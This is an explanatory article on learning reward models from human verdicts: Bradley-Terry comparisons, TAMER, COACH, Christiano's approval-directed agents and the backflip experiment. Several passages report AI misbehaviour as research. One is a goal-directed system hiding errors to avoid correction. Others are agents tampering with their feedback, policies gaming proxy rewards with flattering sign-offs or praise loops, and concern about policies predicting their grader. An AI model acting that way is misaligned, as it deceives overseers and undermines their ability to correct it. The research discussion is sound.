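# Learning a reward model from evaluators' judgments of finished outputs

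## How a verdict becomes a reward: the basic method

Reward modelling is a method for training a computer system to do work that people can judge but cannot easily specify. An evaluator approves or rejects finished pieces of the system's work, or picks the better of two. A second system, the reward model, learns to predict these judgments, and its predictions serve as the score that the first system learns to raise. The best-known application is in chat assistants, where the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, treat it as a central framework for fitting large language models to human preferences.

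### An editor who never gives reasons

A magazine editor reads drafts, accepts some, rejects the rest, and never says why. A programmer has two thousand of these drafts, with the editor's decision on each, and wants to build a program that writes drafts the editor would accept. If the program learned by sending its drafts to the editor, it would need far more attempts than anyone could read. So the programmer first builds another program to predict the editor's decisions, and the writing program learns from those predictions instead.

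Each finished draft is an *output*, the editor who judges it is the *evaluator*, and each recorded decision is a *verdict*. A verdict can be an approval or rejection of one output, or a preference between two. The writing program is the *policy*. When the policy is a language model, it assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt (the question or request) and produces an output by drawing one response according to those probabilities.

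In *reinforcement learning*, the policy produces an output, receives a number for it called the *reward*, and changes so that outputs like the highly rewarded ones become more probable. In a video game, the reward can be the score. Nobody has such a number for a magazine draft, so the programmer uses a *reward model*, which has learned to predict the evaluator's verdicts, and its prediction serves as the reward. This prediction is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the *true reward*, which is what the editor actually wants from a draft and which neither program ever has access to.

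The main reason to use a reward model is cost. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents this way. They note that such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and that having a person score all of it would be far too expensive. With a reward model, a modest number of verdicts can replace a very large number of judgments, but nearly all the rewards the policy receives are then guesses about what the evaluator would have decided.

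### Approve or reject

The reward model reads an output and returns a single number, the score $s$. To turn the score into a prediction about the editor, the programmer subtracts a threshold $t$ and passes the difference through the logistic function:

$$P(\text{approve}) = \sigma(s - t), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. A draft that scores exactly at the threshold has a 50% chance of approval. The chance is 73% one point above the threshold and 27% one point below it.

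At the start of training the scores mean nothing. To correct them, the programmer takes each draft on file, finds the probability that the model gave to the verdict the editor really reached, and takes the negative of its natural logarithm. This is the cross-entropy loss. With $v = 1$ for an approval, $v = 0$ for a rejection, and $p$ for the predicted probability of approval, it reads

$$L = -\big[\,v \log p + (1 - v)\log(1 - p)\,\big]$$

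If the model gave a draft a 73% chance of approval and the editor approved it, the loss is 0.31. If the editor rejected it, the loss is 1.31, because the model gave rejection only a 27% chance. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over the whole file. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, gives the same loss for models that predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. Each solution has its own label, so training doesn't require comparing it with a second solution.

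Software companies collect enormous numbers of such verdicts. The code editor Cursor suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer either presses Tab to accept it or ignores it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes two ways to avoid showing bad suggestions. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used one of them. It applied a logistic formula to 11 facts about the situation, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing when the result was below 15%. Jackson and colleagues suspect that the formula predicts acceptance.

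Cursor trained the policy directly on the verdicts, without a separate predictor. In a simplified version of its scheme, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the average reward for showing it is $0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$. The policy therefore maximizes its average reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

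### A preference between two outputs

Most reward models for language models learn from comparisons instead. People often find it far easier to state a preference than to give consistent marks, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, observe. The usual formula dates from 1952 and bears the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that the evaluator prefers output A to output B is

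$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B)$$

B's score replaces the threshold. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and $1/(1 + e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the evaluator prefers A. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual verdict:

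$$L = -\log \sigma(s_{\text{preferred}} - s_{\text{other}})$$

| Preferred output's score minus the other's | Probability the model gave to the verdict | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 |

The size of each correction is proportional to the slope of the loss, which equals the probability the model gave to the verdict that did not happen. With scores of 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B, the model gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. If the evaluator does prefer A, a training step of size 1 applied directly to the scores would raise A by 0.27 and lower B by 0.27, which would increase that chance to 82%. If the evaluator prefers B instead, each score would move by 0.73 in the opposite direction, and the model would then give B a 61% chance. Real training steps are much smaller, and they change the network's parameters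 rather than the scores directly, so one verdict on two drafts also shifts the scores of drafts the evaluator has never seen.

The reward model is usually a language model too. According to Liu and colleagues, engineers take a model already trained on a large body of text and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy on these scores, normally with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. The penalty is there because the score is a proxy for the true reward, and training hard on it can raise the score while the true reward falls (overoptimization). Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

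Evaluators change their minds and disagree with one another, so the same pair can get different verdicts. Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimizing the loss still brings the predicted probabilities as close to the real frequencies as the Bradley-Terry formula allows. If evaluators prefer A in 73 cases out of 100, the average loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by 1.0, and it rises if the gap is larger or smaller.

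The formula is restrictive, however, because it assumes that one number per output can account for every comparison. Suppose the editor prefers A to B for its style, B to C for its accuracy, and C to A for its brevity, each time with a probability of 73%. Then A has to score a point more than B, B a point more than C, and C a point more than A, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three drafts the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper, states the general condition that the score gaps around any such loop must add up to zero.

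### What the verdicts leave undetermined

If the programmer adds 100 to both scores in the example, they become 102 and 101. The difference is still 1.0, so the prediction is still 73% and the loss does not change. The same holds if the programmer adds one constant to the score of every answer about tax law and another to the score of every poem about a goldfish, as long as the evaluator compared tax answers only with tax answers and poems only with poems. A tax answer that scores 5.0 is therefore not necessarily better than a poem that scores 3.0. How the two scales line up depends on how the network generalizes, and this has not been checked against any verdict. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device".

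This often does no harm, because a policy needs only the order of the possible tax answers to answer the tax question well, and adding a constant to all their rewards doesn't change that order. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test, under which ambiguity in a learned reward matters only if the rewards that fit the data would lead to different results in the intended use. The ambiguity might matter for the magazine, because if every draft in a batch is poor, comparisons will identify the least poor one without indicating that the editor should print none of them. One remedy is to compare outputs for different prompts, which the theory allows, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out, but people may not be able to judge sensibly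 whether a tax answer is better than a poem.

Approve-or-reject verdicts set an absolute level for scores, since a 50% chance of approval means the same for a tax answer as for a poem. But that level depends on the evaluator as much as on the output. If a draft scores 2.0, a lenient editor with a threshold of 1.0 has a 73% chance of accepting it, while a strict editor with a threshold of 3.0 has a 27% chance. The probability of approval depends only on the difference $s - t$ between the draft's score and the editor's threshold, so many rejections may come from bad drafts or a demanding editor. Mixing verdicts from different editors is worse, because if the lenient editor handles sport and the strict one handles politics, the model will learn to score sport drafts higher than politics drafts of the same quality. Comparisons avoid this problem because the same editor judges both drafts, so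 the threshold cancels out.

The way a company collects its verdicts also shifts the level of the scores. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the company's chatbot would put a heart emoji on a reply. Users did this for only roughly 0.1% of replies, so the researchers raised the share of replies with hearts in the training data to 10%. In the logistic formula, that change alone adds about 4.7 to every score. The ranking of replies can stay the same, but a prediction of 10% from such a model does not mean that one user in ten would press the heart.

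A single verdict also doesn't show how strongly the evaluator felt. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. These choices don't show which preference is stronger. Strength matters when outcomes are uncertain, because it determines whether an action that usually goes well but occasionally goes very badly is worth the risk.

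Repeated verdicts can reveal how far apart two outputs are when evaluators are inconsistent. If they prefer A to B 73% of the time and C to D 95% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model estimates reward gaps of 1.0 and 2.9. If they always prefer A, the model can't estimate the gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons can reveal the sizes of the gaps, while perfectly consistent ones reveal only the order. Their proof requires unlimited data and evaluators whose mistakes follow the logistic formula exactly, which is a strong assumption about people. Kaufmann and colleagues instead infer the strength of a preference from response times, because people often decide faster when they care more. In tests with simulated response times, their method matched the ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data.

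The verdict also leaves out the editor's reasons. The editor may have rejected a draft for its argument, its length or a misspelt name in the first line, and the loss is the same in each case. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the training objective contains the preference but not the qualities that decided it. A model can recover some of the reasons from patterns across many verdicts, but only where those patterns distinguish one reason from another. If every draft with a weak argument is also long, a dislike of length fits the verdicts as well as a dislike of weak arguments.

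### Demonstrations and hand-written rewards

People can also show what they want without giving verdicts. The editor could write a few model articles, called *demonstrations*. Or the programmer could write a *reward function* by hand, such as one that gives a draft one point for each source it cites and subtracts one point for every hundred words over the limit.

Hand-written functions work well in games, where the rules already define success. Outside them the trouble starts quickly. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg: the function has to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple one will often produce behaviour that earns the reward without satisfying anybody. (Inverse reward design, a method from the same year, treats such a function as evidence of what its author meant and not as the goal itself.)

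A policy can copy demonstrations directly, or a program can infer from them a reward that would explain them, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. Both methods require someone who can do the task, and people cannot easily demonstrate how to move a robot with many joints and a body unlike their own. Liu and colleagues add that good written demonstrations are slow and expensive to produce, and that no single response is correct for qualities such as tone or creativity.

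In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert argues that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one. The editor may recognize a decent short story without being able to write one. But an example article contains many decisions about wording and structure, while an acceptance is a single yes. Developers of language models therefore tend to train the policy on demonstrations first, then turn to verdicts once it produces outputs worth comparing.

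### Prediction error and evaluator error

When the reward model gives a high score to a bad draft from the writing program, the cause may be *prediction error*, where the editor would have rejected the draft and the model failed to predict it. It may also be *evaluator error*, where the model correctly predicts the editor's verdict, as the programmer built it to do, but the editor would have accepted the draft because, for example, a confident tone hid a false claim.

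To call a verdict wrong, we need a standard other than the verdict itself. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* uses the judgment the evaluator would reach after full consideration, rather than the one a busy person gives. The standard can also be the designer's intention or, in mathematics, the correct answer.

Prediction error is fairly easy to measure. The programmer sets aside some verdicts, trains the model on the rest, and counts how often it predicts the ones set aside. Training on more verdicts usually reduces the error. Neither step reveals or corrects evaluator error, because the verdicts set aside contain the same mistakes as the others, and with more verdicts the model only learns those mistakes more accurately. If evaluators consistently prefer familiar formats, that preference fits the Bradley-Terry formula and becomes part of the reward. The same happens if they reward confidence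 even when the answer is wrong, a habit that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions. Lambert calls the accuracy of a reward model "a proxy for a proxy", which seems right because it measures agreement with verdicts, which are themselves a stand-in for what people want.

Meta's heart-emoji model shows how much the two errors can differ. Han and colleagues compared its average scores for ten versions of the chatbot with the change in hearts that each version received from real users. The correlation was 0.95, so the model predicted the average user's response extremely well. But it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users seldom put a heart on a refusal, and the researchers warn that on its own it would give too much weight to a positive tone. When they trained a policy too hard on its scores, the policy began to end its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!".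 They count this as a failure of the reward, but it is less clear which of the two errors caused it, since the model's prediction was right if users did press the heart more often for such farewells.

Some disagreements fit neither description. Suppose that sixty evaluators always prefer a formal draft and forty always prefer an informal one. Their pooled verdicts produce a score gap of 0.4, the same as if all hundred leaned slightly towards the formal draft. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooled comparisons do not recover one neutral human preference, and that the single score depends on whom the developers asked and how they combined the answers. A policy trained on that score will write formally for everyone, including the forty who prefer the informal draft, even though the reward model has predicted the pooled verdicts correctly and none of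 the evaluators has made a mistake.

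## Agents that choose what a human trainer is predicted to approve: TAMER and COACH

In an older line of research, the evaluator watches a system work and presses a button when it does something good or bad, whereas the magazine editor reads only finished drafts. The system is an *agent*, a policy that takes one action after another, each of which changes the situation it faces next. The evaluator is its *trainer*.

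### TAMER, step by step

In *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), Knox and Stone (2008) built such an agent for the video game Tetris. In Tetris, pieces made of four squares fall one at a time into a pit ten squares wide. A row disappears once it is full, and the game ends when the pile reaches the top. The agent chooses where each piece lands.

After a piece lands, the trainer can press one key to reward the move or another to punish it. A reward model, written $\hat H(s,a)$, predicts this signal for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. In Tetris it is a weighted sum of the changes that a move makes to 22 measurements of the board, such as the height of each column and the number of holes (empty squares with a block somewhere above them). When the trainer sends a signal $h$, the program compares it with the prediction and shifts the weights $w$ in proportion to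 the error:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big(h - \hat H(s,a)\big)\,f$$

Here $f$ is the list of changes and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Suppose the trainer punishes a move that leaves a hole. The weight on holes falls, and the model predicts less approval for other moves that leave holes, including moves on boards the trainer has never seen. If the trainer presses nothing, the weights don't change, because the trainer may be satisfied or may have stopped paying attention.

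For the next piece, the agent computes $\hat H$ for every possible landing place and chooses the place with the highest value. It doesn't look any further ahead, whereas reinforcement learning normally trains a policy to maximize its total future reward. Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered the consequences, so that a punishment for leaving a hole accounts for all the rows the hole will block later.

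Whether that assumption holds can change what the agent does. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a step to the left earns about 4 points immediately and about 14 in the end, while a step to the right earns about 10 either way. A TAMER agent will go left if the trainer rates the steps by their final totals, but right if the trainer rates them by their immediate points. Far-sighted algorithms would spare the trainer from having to estimate the totals, but Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) found them harder to design.

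In Tetris the agent acts less than once a second, so it is clear which move the trainer's key press refers to. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, added a faster task, Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out. The car acts about every 0.15 seconds, so it has already taken more actions by the time a trainer reacts to one.

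The program therefore divides the credit for each press among the last few actions, giving each a share equal to the probability that it was the one the trainer meant. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed a reaction time between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, with every value equally likely. If a press arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

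### A fast start and a low ceiling

Nine people trained the Tetris agent, and four of them had no background in computer science. They practised twice before the attempt that counted, which Knox and Stone told them would take about 15 minutes. The trainers knew the aim was to clear as many rows as possible, but the agent never received the score. By its third game, the agent cleared 65.89 rows on average.

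Programs that learned from the game itself learned far more slowly at first. One cleared 5 rows in its third game and needed about 120 games to reach its peak of 50. Another learned nothing in its first 500 games, but after 3,000 games it was clearing 586,103 rows per game, far more than any TAMER agent.

Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not train the agent to play any better. Knox and Stone suspect that the way their program updates its weights, rather than the trainers, limited how well the agent could play, since similar updates had also failed in Tetris without a human trainer.

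The advantage was smaller in Mountain Car, where 19 people trained agents. On average, their agents beat a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for the first five attempts and then performed about as well as it did.

### Judging a move and judging a result

A TAMER trainer judges the agent's behavior as it happens, whereas an evaluator of finished outputs already knows how they turned out. The trainer's feedback helps the agent learn which actions were mistakes, which a rejection at the end would not reveal. But the trainer has to guess quickly whether an unusual action will lead to a good result, and can't take back approval if it doesn't.

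In their survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) consider judging a whole stretch of behaviour much less demanding than judging each action, because the evaluator can look at the outcome directly. It also takes far fewer judgments, as with the comparisons of short clips that Christiano and colleagues used.

The trainer also watches the agent learn, and may judge its next move in light of what it was doing a minute ago. An editor can review a finished draft later, without knowing anything about the program that wrote it.

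### The same step, praised and punished

Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved. In their Tetris experiment, trainers gave much less feedback per game after the third game, although the games lasted about as long as before. Rising standards or fatigue could explain the drop.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) ran a more controlled test by asking people online to train a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. After every step, the trainer set a slider between −50 and 50, labeled from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

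The dog didn't learn anything. In the first two rounds, depending on the group, it walked straight across the green squares ("bad"), took a detour around them ("alright") or took the shortest permitted route ("good"). In the third round every dog took the detour, so all the trainers saw the same first step in that round, and only the dog's earlier behavior differed between groups.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback on the same step | Median |
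|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen the dog do worse tended to praise the step, and the others tended to punish it. A function that gives the step one fixed number cannot match both reactions. If the groups were equal in size, the number with the smallest squared error would be the average, −6.4, so the model would predict disapproval of a step that the first group tended to praise. More feedback would not help, because the verdicts depend on the agent's earlier behaviour, which the model has no information about.

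Trainers can also praise a good action less and less as the agent takes it more reliably, much as a dog owner gradually stops giving treats for sitting. MacGlashan and colleagues call this *diminishing returns*. It saves the trainer effort, and nobody has to decide when training ends.

A TAMER agent, however, treats weaker praise as evidence that the action is worse than it seemed. MacGlashan and colleagues deliberately produced this failure with a small wheeled robot. They gave it a burst of rapid rewards for standing still in front of a ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stood still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

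Suppose the predicted approval was 8 for staying and 5 for driving. A single press worth 1 is far below 8, so the update lowers the prediction for staying, and the robot drives once that prediction falls below 5. If the trainer had not pressed at all, the prediction would have stayed at 8, because TAMER ignores silence.

### COACH: better or worse than usual

One alternative is to treat the presses as points and train the agent to collect as many as it can. MacGlashan and colleagues note that this often leads to loops, in which the agent goes on earning praise without doing what the trainer wanted. Their own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats each press as a comparison with the agent's usual behaviour. The formal name for this comparison is the *advantage*:

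$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as usual. $V^{\pi}(s)$ is what it can expect if it also chooses its current action as usual. Suppose the dog's routes are worth 0 across the green squares, 6 by the detour and 10 by the shortest permitted way. The detour then has an advantage of 6 for a dog that always crosses the green squares and −4 for a dog that always takes the shortest permitted way.

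Diminishing returns follow from the same formula. If the dog takes the detour with probability $p$ and otherwise crosses the green squares, its usual result is $6p$, so the advantage of the detour is $6 - 6p$. The advantage is 6 when the dog never takes the detour, 3 when it takes it half the time, and 0 when it always does.

COACH has no reward model. It puts the trainer's signal $f$ directly into the update of the policy's parameters $\theta$:

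$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The last term is the direction that makes the action more probable. Even faint praise strengthens the action, and silence changes nothing. The single reward that made the TAMER robot drive forward would therefore make a COACH robot more likely to stay. The disadvantage is that COACH can learn only from a live trainer, whereas a reward model can keep scoring new behaviour after the trainer has left.

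With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each, including following a ball and going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. TAMER learned three of the five. The comparison was not neutral, because the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately gave less praise over time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) later extended COACH to neural networks that learned tasks in the video game Minecraft from the screen image, with 10 to 15 minutes of feedback.

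The dog experiment is stronger evidence against a fixed function than for the advantage. An "alright" dog that takes the detour again is doing what it usually does, so the advantage of its first step is zero, but trainers gave it −18.3. They seem to have judged it partly against the best possible route.

Trainers also differ in how they give feedback. Zhang and colleagues describe studies in which some trainers mostly rewarded and others mostly punished, and in which researchers could change the meaning of a trainer's silence by changing the instructions. Shah and colleagues found that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy if the trainer gives immediate rewards or only marks each action right or wrong. They proved that a modified version converges with both of these kinds of feedback and with advantage feedback.

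### Christiano's approval-directed agents

In 2014 Paul Christiano, later the first author of the paper on clip comparisons, proposed a rule like TAMER's for much more capable systems. His essay *Approval directed agents*, on the website Arbital, describes an evaluator called Hugh and an AI system called Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Hugh seldom has to rate anything in practice, and Christiano imagines many such systems working for him while he relaxes.

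The alternative is a system that takes whatever action best achieves its goal. Christiano argues that mistakes in such a goal are more dangerous than mistakes in approval. Suppose Hugh is apathetic and judges only superficially. A system that inferred a goal from his judgments might pursue the wrong one with all its ability, and would have a reason to hide this so that Hugh wouldn't correct it. Arthur would hide a mistake only if it predicted that Hugh would approve of hiding it. Otherwise it would do sloppy work, and Hugh would notice and fix the problem.

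In a later essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano applies the same reasoning to switching a system off. An approval-directed system shuts down if its users would rather it did, even if it believes it could serve them better by staying on.

The argument works best when mistakes are visible and reversible, but a mistake in one example from Christiano's first essay might be neither. Arthur has to decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh would instead give a fatal crossing −1,000, the expected rating is about −9 and Arthur doesn't cross. Ratings of only 1 or 0 don't show how bad an action is, and here that could kill someone. Christiano also wrote that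 in a high-stakes situation he would not want to use the version in which Arthur learns Hugh's ratings from examples, which is the version closest to reward modelling.

An agent's action might also corrupt the feedback on that action, for instance by changing the recorded score. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the policy chooses two actions independently at each step. The agent carries out one, the evaluator rates the other, and training makes only the rated action more or less likely. In a simulated world where agents could tamper with their feedback, those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did so in 78% of episodes, those trained with plain approval in 18%, and those trained with decoupled approval in 6%, the same rate as an agent with secure feedback. The evaluator was a program, and the paper's proof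 assumes that tampering shifts all ratings equally. The proof would not cover a proposed action that distorts the evaluator's judgment merely by being read, a danger that Christiano also raises.

### When the evaluator knows less than the system

Arthur takes only actions it expects Hugh to rate highly, so its decisions are limited by whichever of the two is less able. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if Arthur could see better ones.

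Christiano replies in part that the hypothetical Hugh can think about one move for hours, use powerful computers and consult assistants. The TAMER research also gives some reason to think that the evaluator's own skill at the task need not limit the agent's. Zhang and colleagues report that agents trained with a later version of TAMER, which uses neural networks, played better than the people who had trained them.

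Christiano also argues that Hugh needs to know only what Arthur knows. If one of two boxes contains a diamond and Arthur has to choose between them, Hugh can rate the choice by working out which box is more likely to contain the diamond, given Arthur's evidence. He doesn't have to find out where it is. That is a much smaller task than judging a goal for the whole future, which might require evaluating billions of years of history.

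Judging Arthur's actions is still a large task for Hugh if Arthur is much more capable than he is. In *Learn policies or goals?*, Christiano suggests that Hugh could judge with the help of another approval-directed system, and that each generation of systems could help people evaluate the next. This works only if Hugh and his assistant can together follow what the new system is doing. If the ratings are also training data, someone has to actually produce them, perhaps in a week of work rather than after unlimited reflection. Christiano calls it a big open question whether that would leave people well enough informed.

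### Goals inside the prediction

Other researchers objected that goals are easier to learn than approval, because there is plenty of evidence about what people want and very little about how they would rate each decision of an AI system. Christiano replies that an approval-directed system can use the same evidence. If it needed the approval of aliens, for example, it could watch them, infer what they value and help them get it. Unlike a goal-directed system, it would treat the inferred goal as an approximation and depart from it when it predicted that the aliens would object.

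But then the system may contain the kind of reasoning the proposal was supposed to avoid. Arthur might perform a calculation because it helps to predict Hugh's ratings, which would make accurate prediction a goal. Christiano's first answer is to apply the rule inside Arthur too, so that it performs the calculation because Hugh would approve of that. Such a system would not search for actions that Hugh rates highly by mistake, since he would not approve of the search. In *Abstract approval-direction* he adds that even if the internal parts did pursue a goal, that goal would be a high rating for the next action, and bad actions would get low ratings. This second answer helps only if the ratings are reliable, and reliable ratings are hard to get from evaluators who know less than the system.

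Christiano thought the question of internal goals was probably the most important one to study next, and guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed. In his 2014 essay, he doubted that anyone could obtain an approval-directed agent by searching through many candidate systems and selecting only on behaviour, because a system that wins approval in every test may not seek it elsewhere. Neural networks are trained by roughly this kind of search. Christiano later decided that it probably could produce such agents, but he made the problem his main research priority. Recent language models raise the opposite concern, that a policy may learn to predict its grader when nobody designed it to.

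## A simulated backflip: learning a reward from comparisons of short clips

TAMER's trainers watched their agents learn, which is feasible for fifteen minutes of Tetris but not for a neural network that needs thousands of hours of practice. Christiano and colleagues let the policy practise on its own and showed people only a small sample of what it did.

Their best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated robot with a single jointed leg. A backflip is easy to recognize but hard to define in a formula. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which multiplied the robot's backward roll by a factor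 that depended on its height and two other quantities. The robot trained with this function also did a backflip, but a less elegant one.

### Acting, comparing and refitting

Three processes run at the same time. The policy acts, and reinforcement learning changes it to raise the predicted reward. A program cuts pairs of one- to two-second clips from the policy's recent behaviour and sends them to a person, who picks the better clip, calls them a tie, or says it's impossible to tell. A third process keeps refitting the reward model to the answers collected so far.

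Most of the evaluators were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They received a one- or two-sentence task description, with instructions to choose the clip in which better things happened and to judge only what they saw. They typically took three to five seconds to answer.

The reward model scores each moment, and a clip's score is the sum of its moments' scores. The difference between the two clips' scores goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. A single comparison doesn't show which moment decided it, but similar moments recur in hundreds of clips, and those that keep appearing in the preferred clips end up with higher scores. The policy therefore gets a reward at every step, even though the evaluators compared only whole clips.

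People sometimes press the wrong button, however obvious the answer is. If one clip scores 10 points more than the other, the plain formula gives only a 0.005% chance that the person prefers the worse one, so a slip of the finger causes almost the largest possible correction. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random:

$$P(A \succ B) = 0.9\,\sigma(s_A - s_B) + 0.05$$

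The worse clip now always has at least a 5% chance of being chosen, so the same mistake changes the scores less than a thousandth as much.

The reward was the average of several models, usually three, each trained on its own random sample of the comparisons. The program drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. If three models predict a 90%, 50% and 10% chance that a person will prefer the left clip, for example, the person's answer will substantially correct at least one of them. But on some tasks this method worked worse than choosing pairs at random. In a direct follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found no advantage to the method and chose their clips at random.

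### 700 comparisons for a robot, 5,500 for a game

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the policy. In eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched policies trained on the real reward, although training was less stable. The researchers also replaced the human evaluators with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher real reward. On most tasks, human comparisons were between half as useful and just as useful as the program's.

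Results in seven Atari games were mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, policies learned a good deal in most of the games. Policies trained on the program's verdicts did nearly as well as those trained on the game score in BeamRider and Pong, but not in Space Invaders or Breakout. In Qbert, the policy trained on human verdicts failed to get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow. Each result with human verdicts comes from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence.

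The method was also cheap. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated that a day of computing cost about $25 and that five hours of comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Reducing the number of comparisons much further would therefore have saved little.

### Why human verdicts sometimes beat the written reward

In the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, training on human verdicts produced a better policy than training on verdicts computed from the written reward. The researchers had asked the contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The written reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but it was crude and helped less.

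Enduro is a racing game that gives points for overtaking. A policy that starts by driving at random seldom overtakes anyone, so it rarely gets a point to learn from. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the car made progress towards passing another, so a policy trained on their preferences could start learning before it overtook anyone. This policy outperformed one trained on the real score with the same learning algorithm, although a different algorithm trained on the score did about as well.

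Rewarding progress towards a goal, known as *reward shaping*, can also go wrong. Ibarz and colleagues found that human verdicts led to clearly worse results than computed ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, a game that requires a lot of exploration. Their evaluators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. The resulting rewards trapped it in repetitive, useless behaviour, much like the loops that MacGlashan and colleagues described in agents that collect praise. The Ant and Enduro results therefore don't show that people generally write better rewards than programmers do, and in Ant the helpful preference came from the researchers' own instructions.

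### Endless rallies in Pong

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. In one version, they collected every comparison at the beginning, so the reward model never learned from anything the policy did later. In Pong, where each player tries to hit a ball past the other's paddle, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but didn't score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

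A beginner at Pong misses most balls, so the early clips probably showed many points lost and very few won. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) gives a more general explanation. After evaluators stop judging clips, the policy keeps reaching situations that nobody has judged, and the reward model has to estimate their value. Training then tends to steer the policy away from situations the model undervalues and toward those it overvalues.

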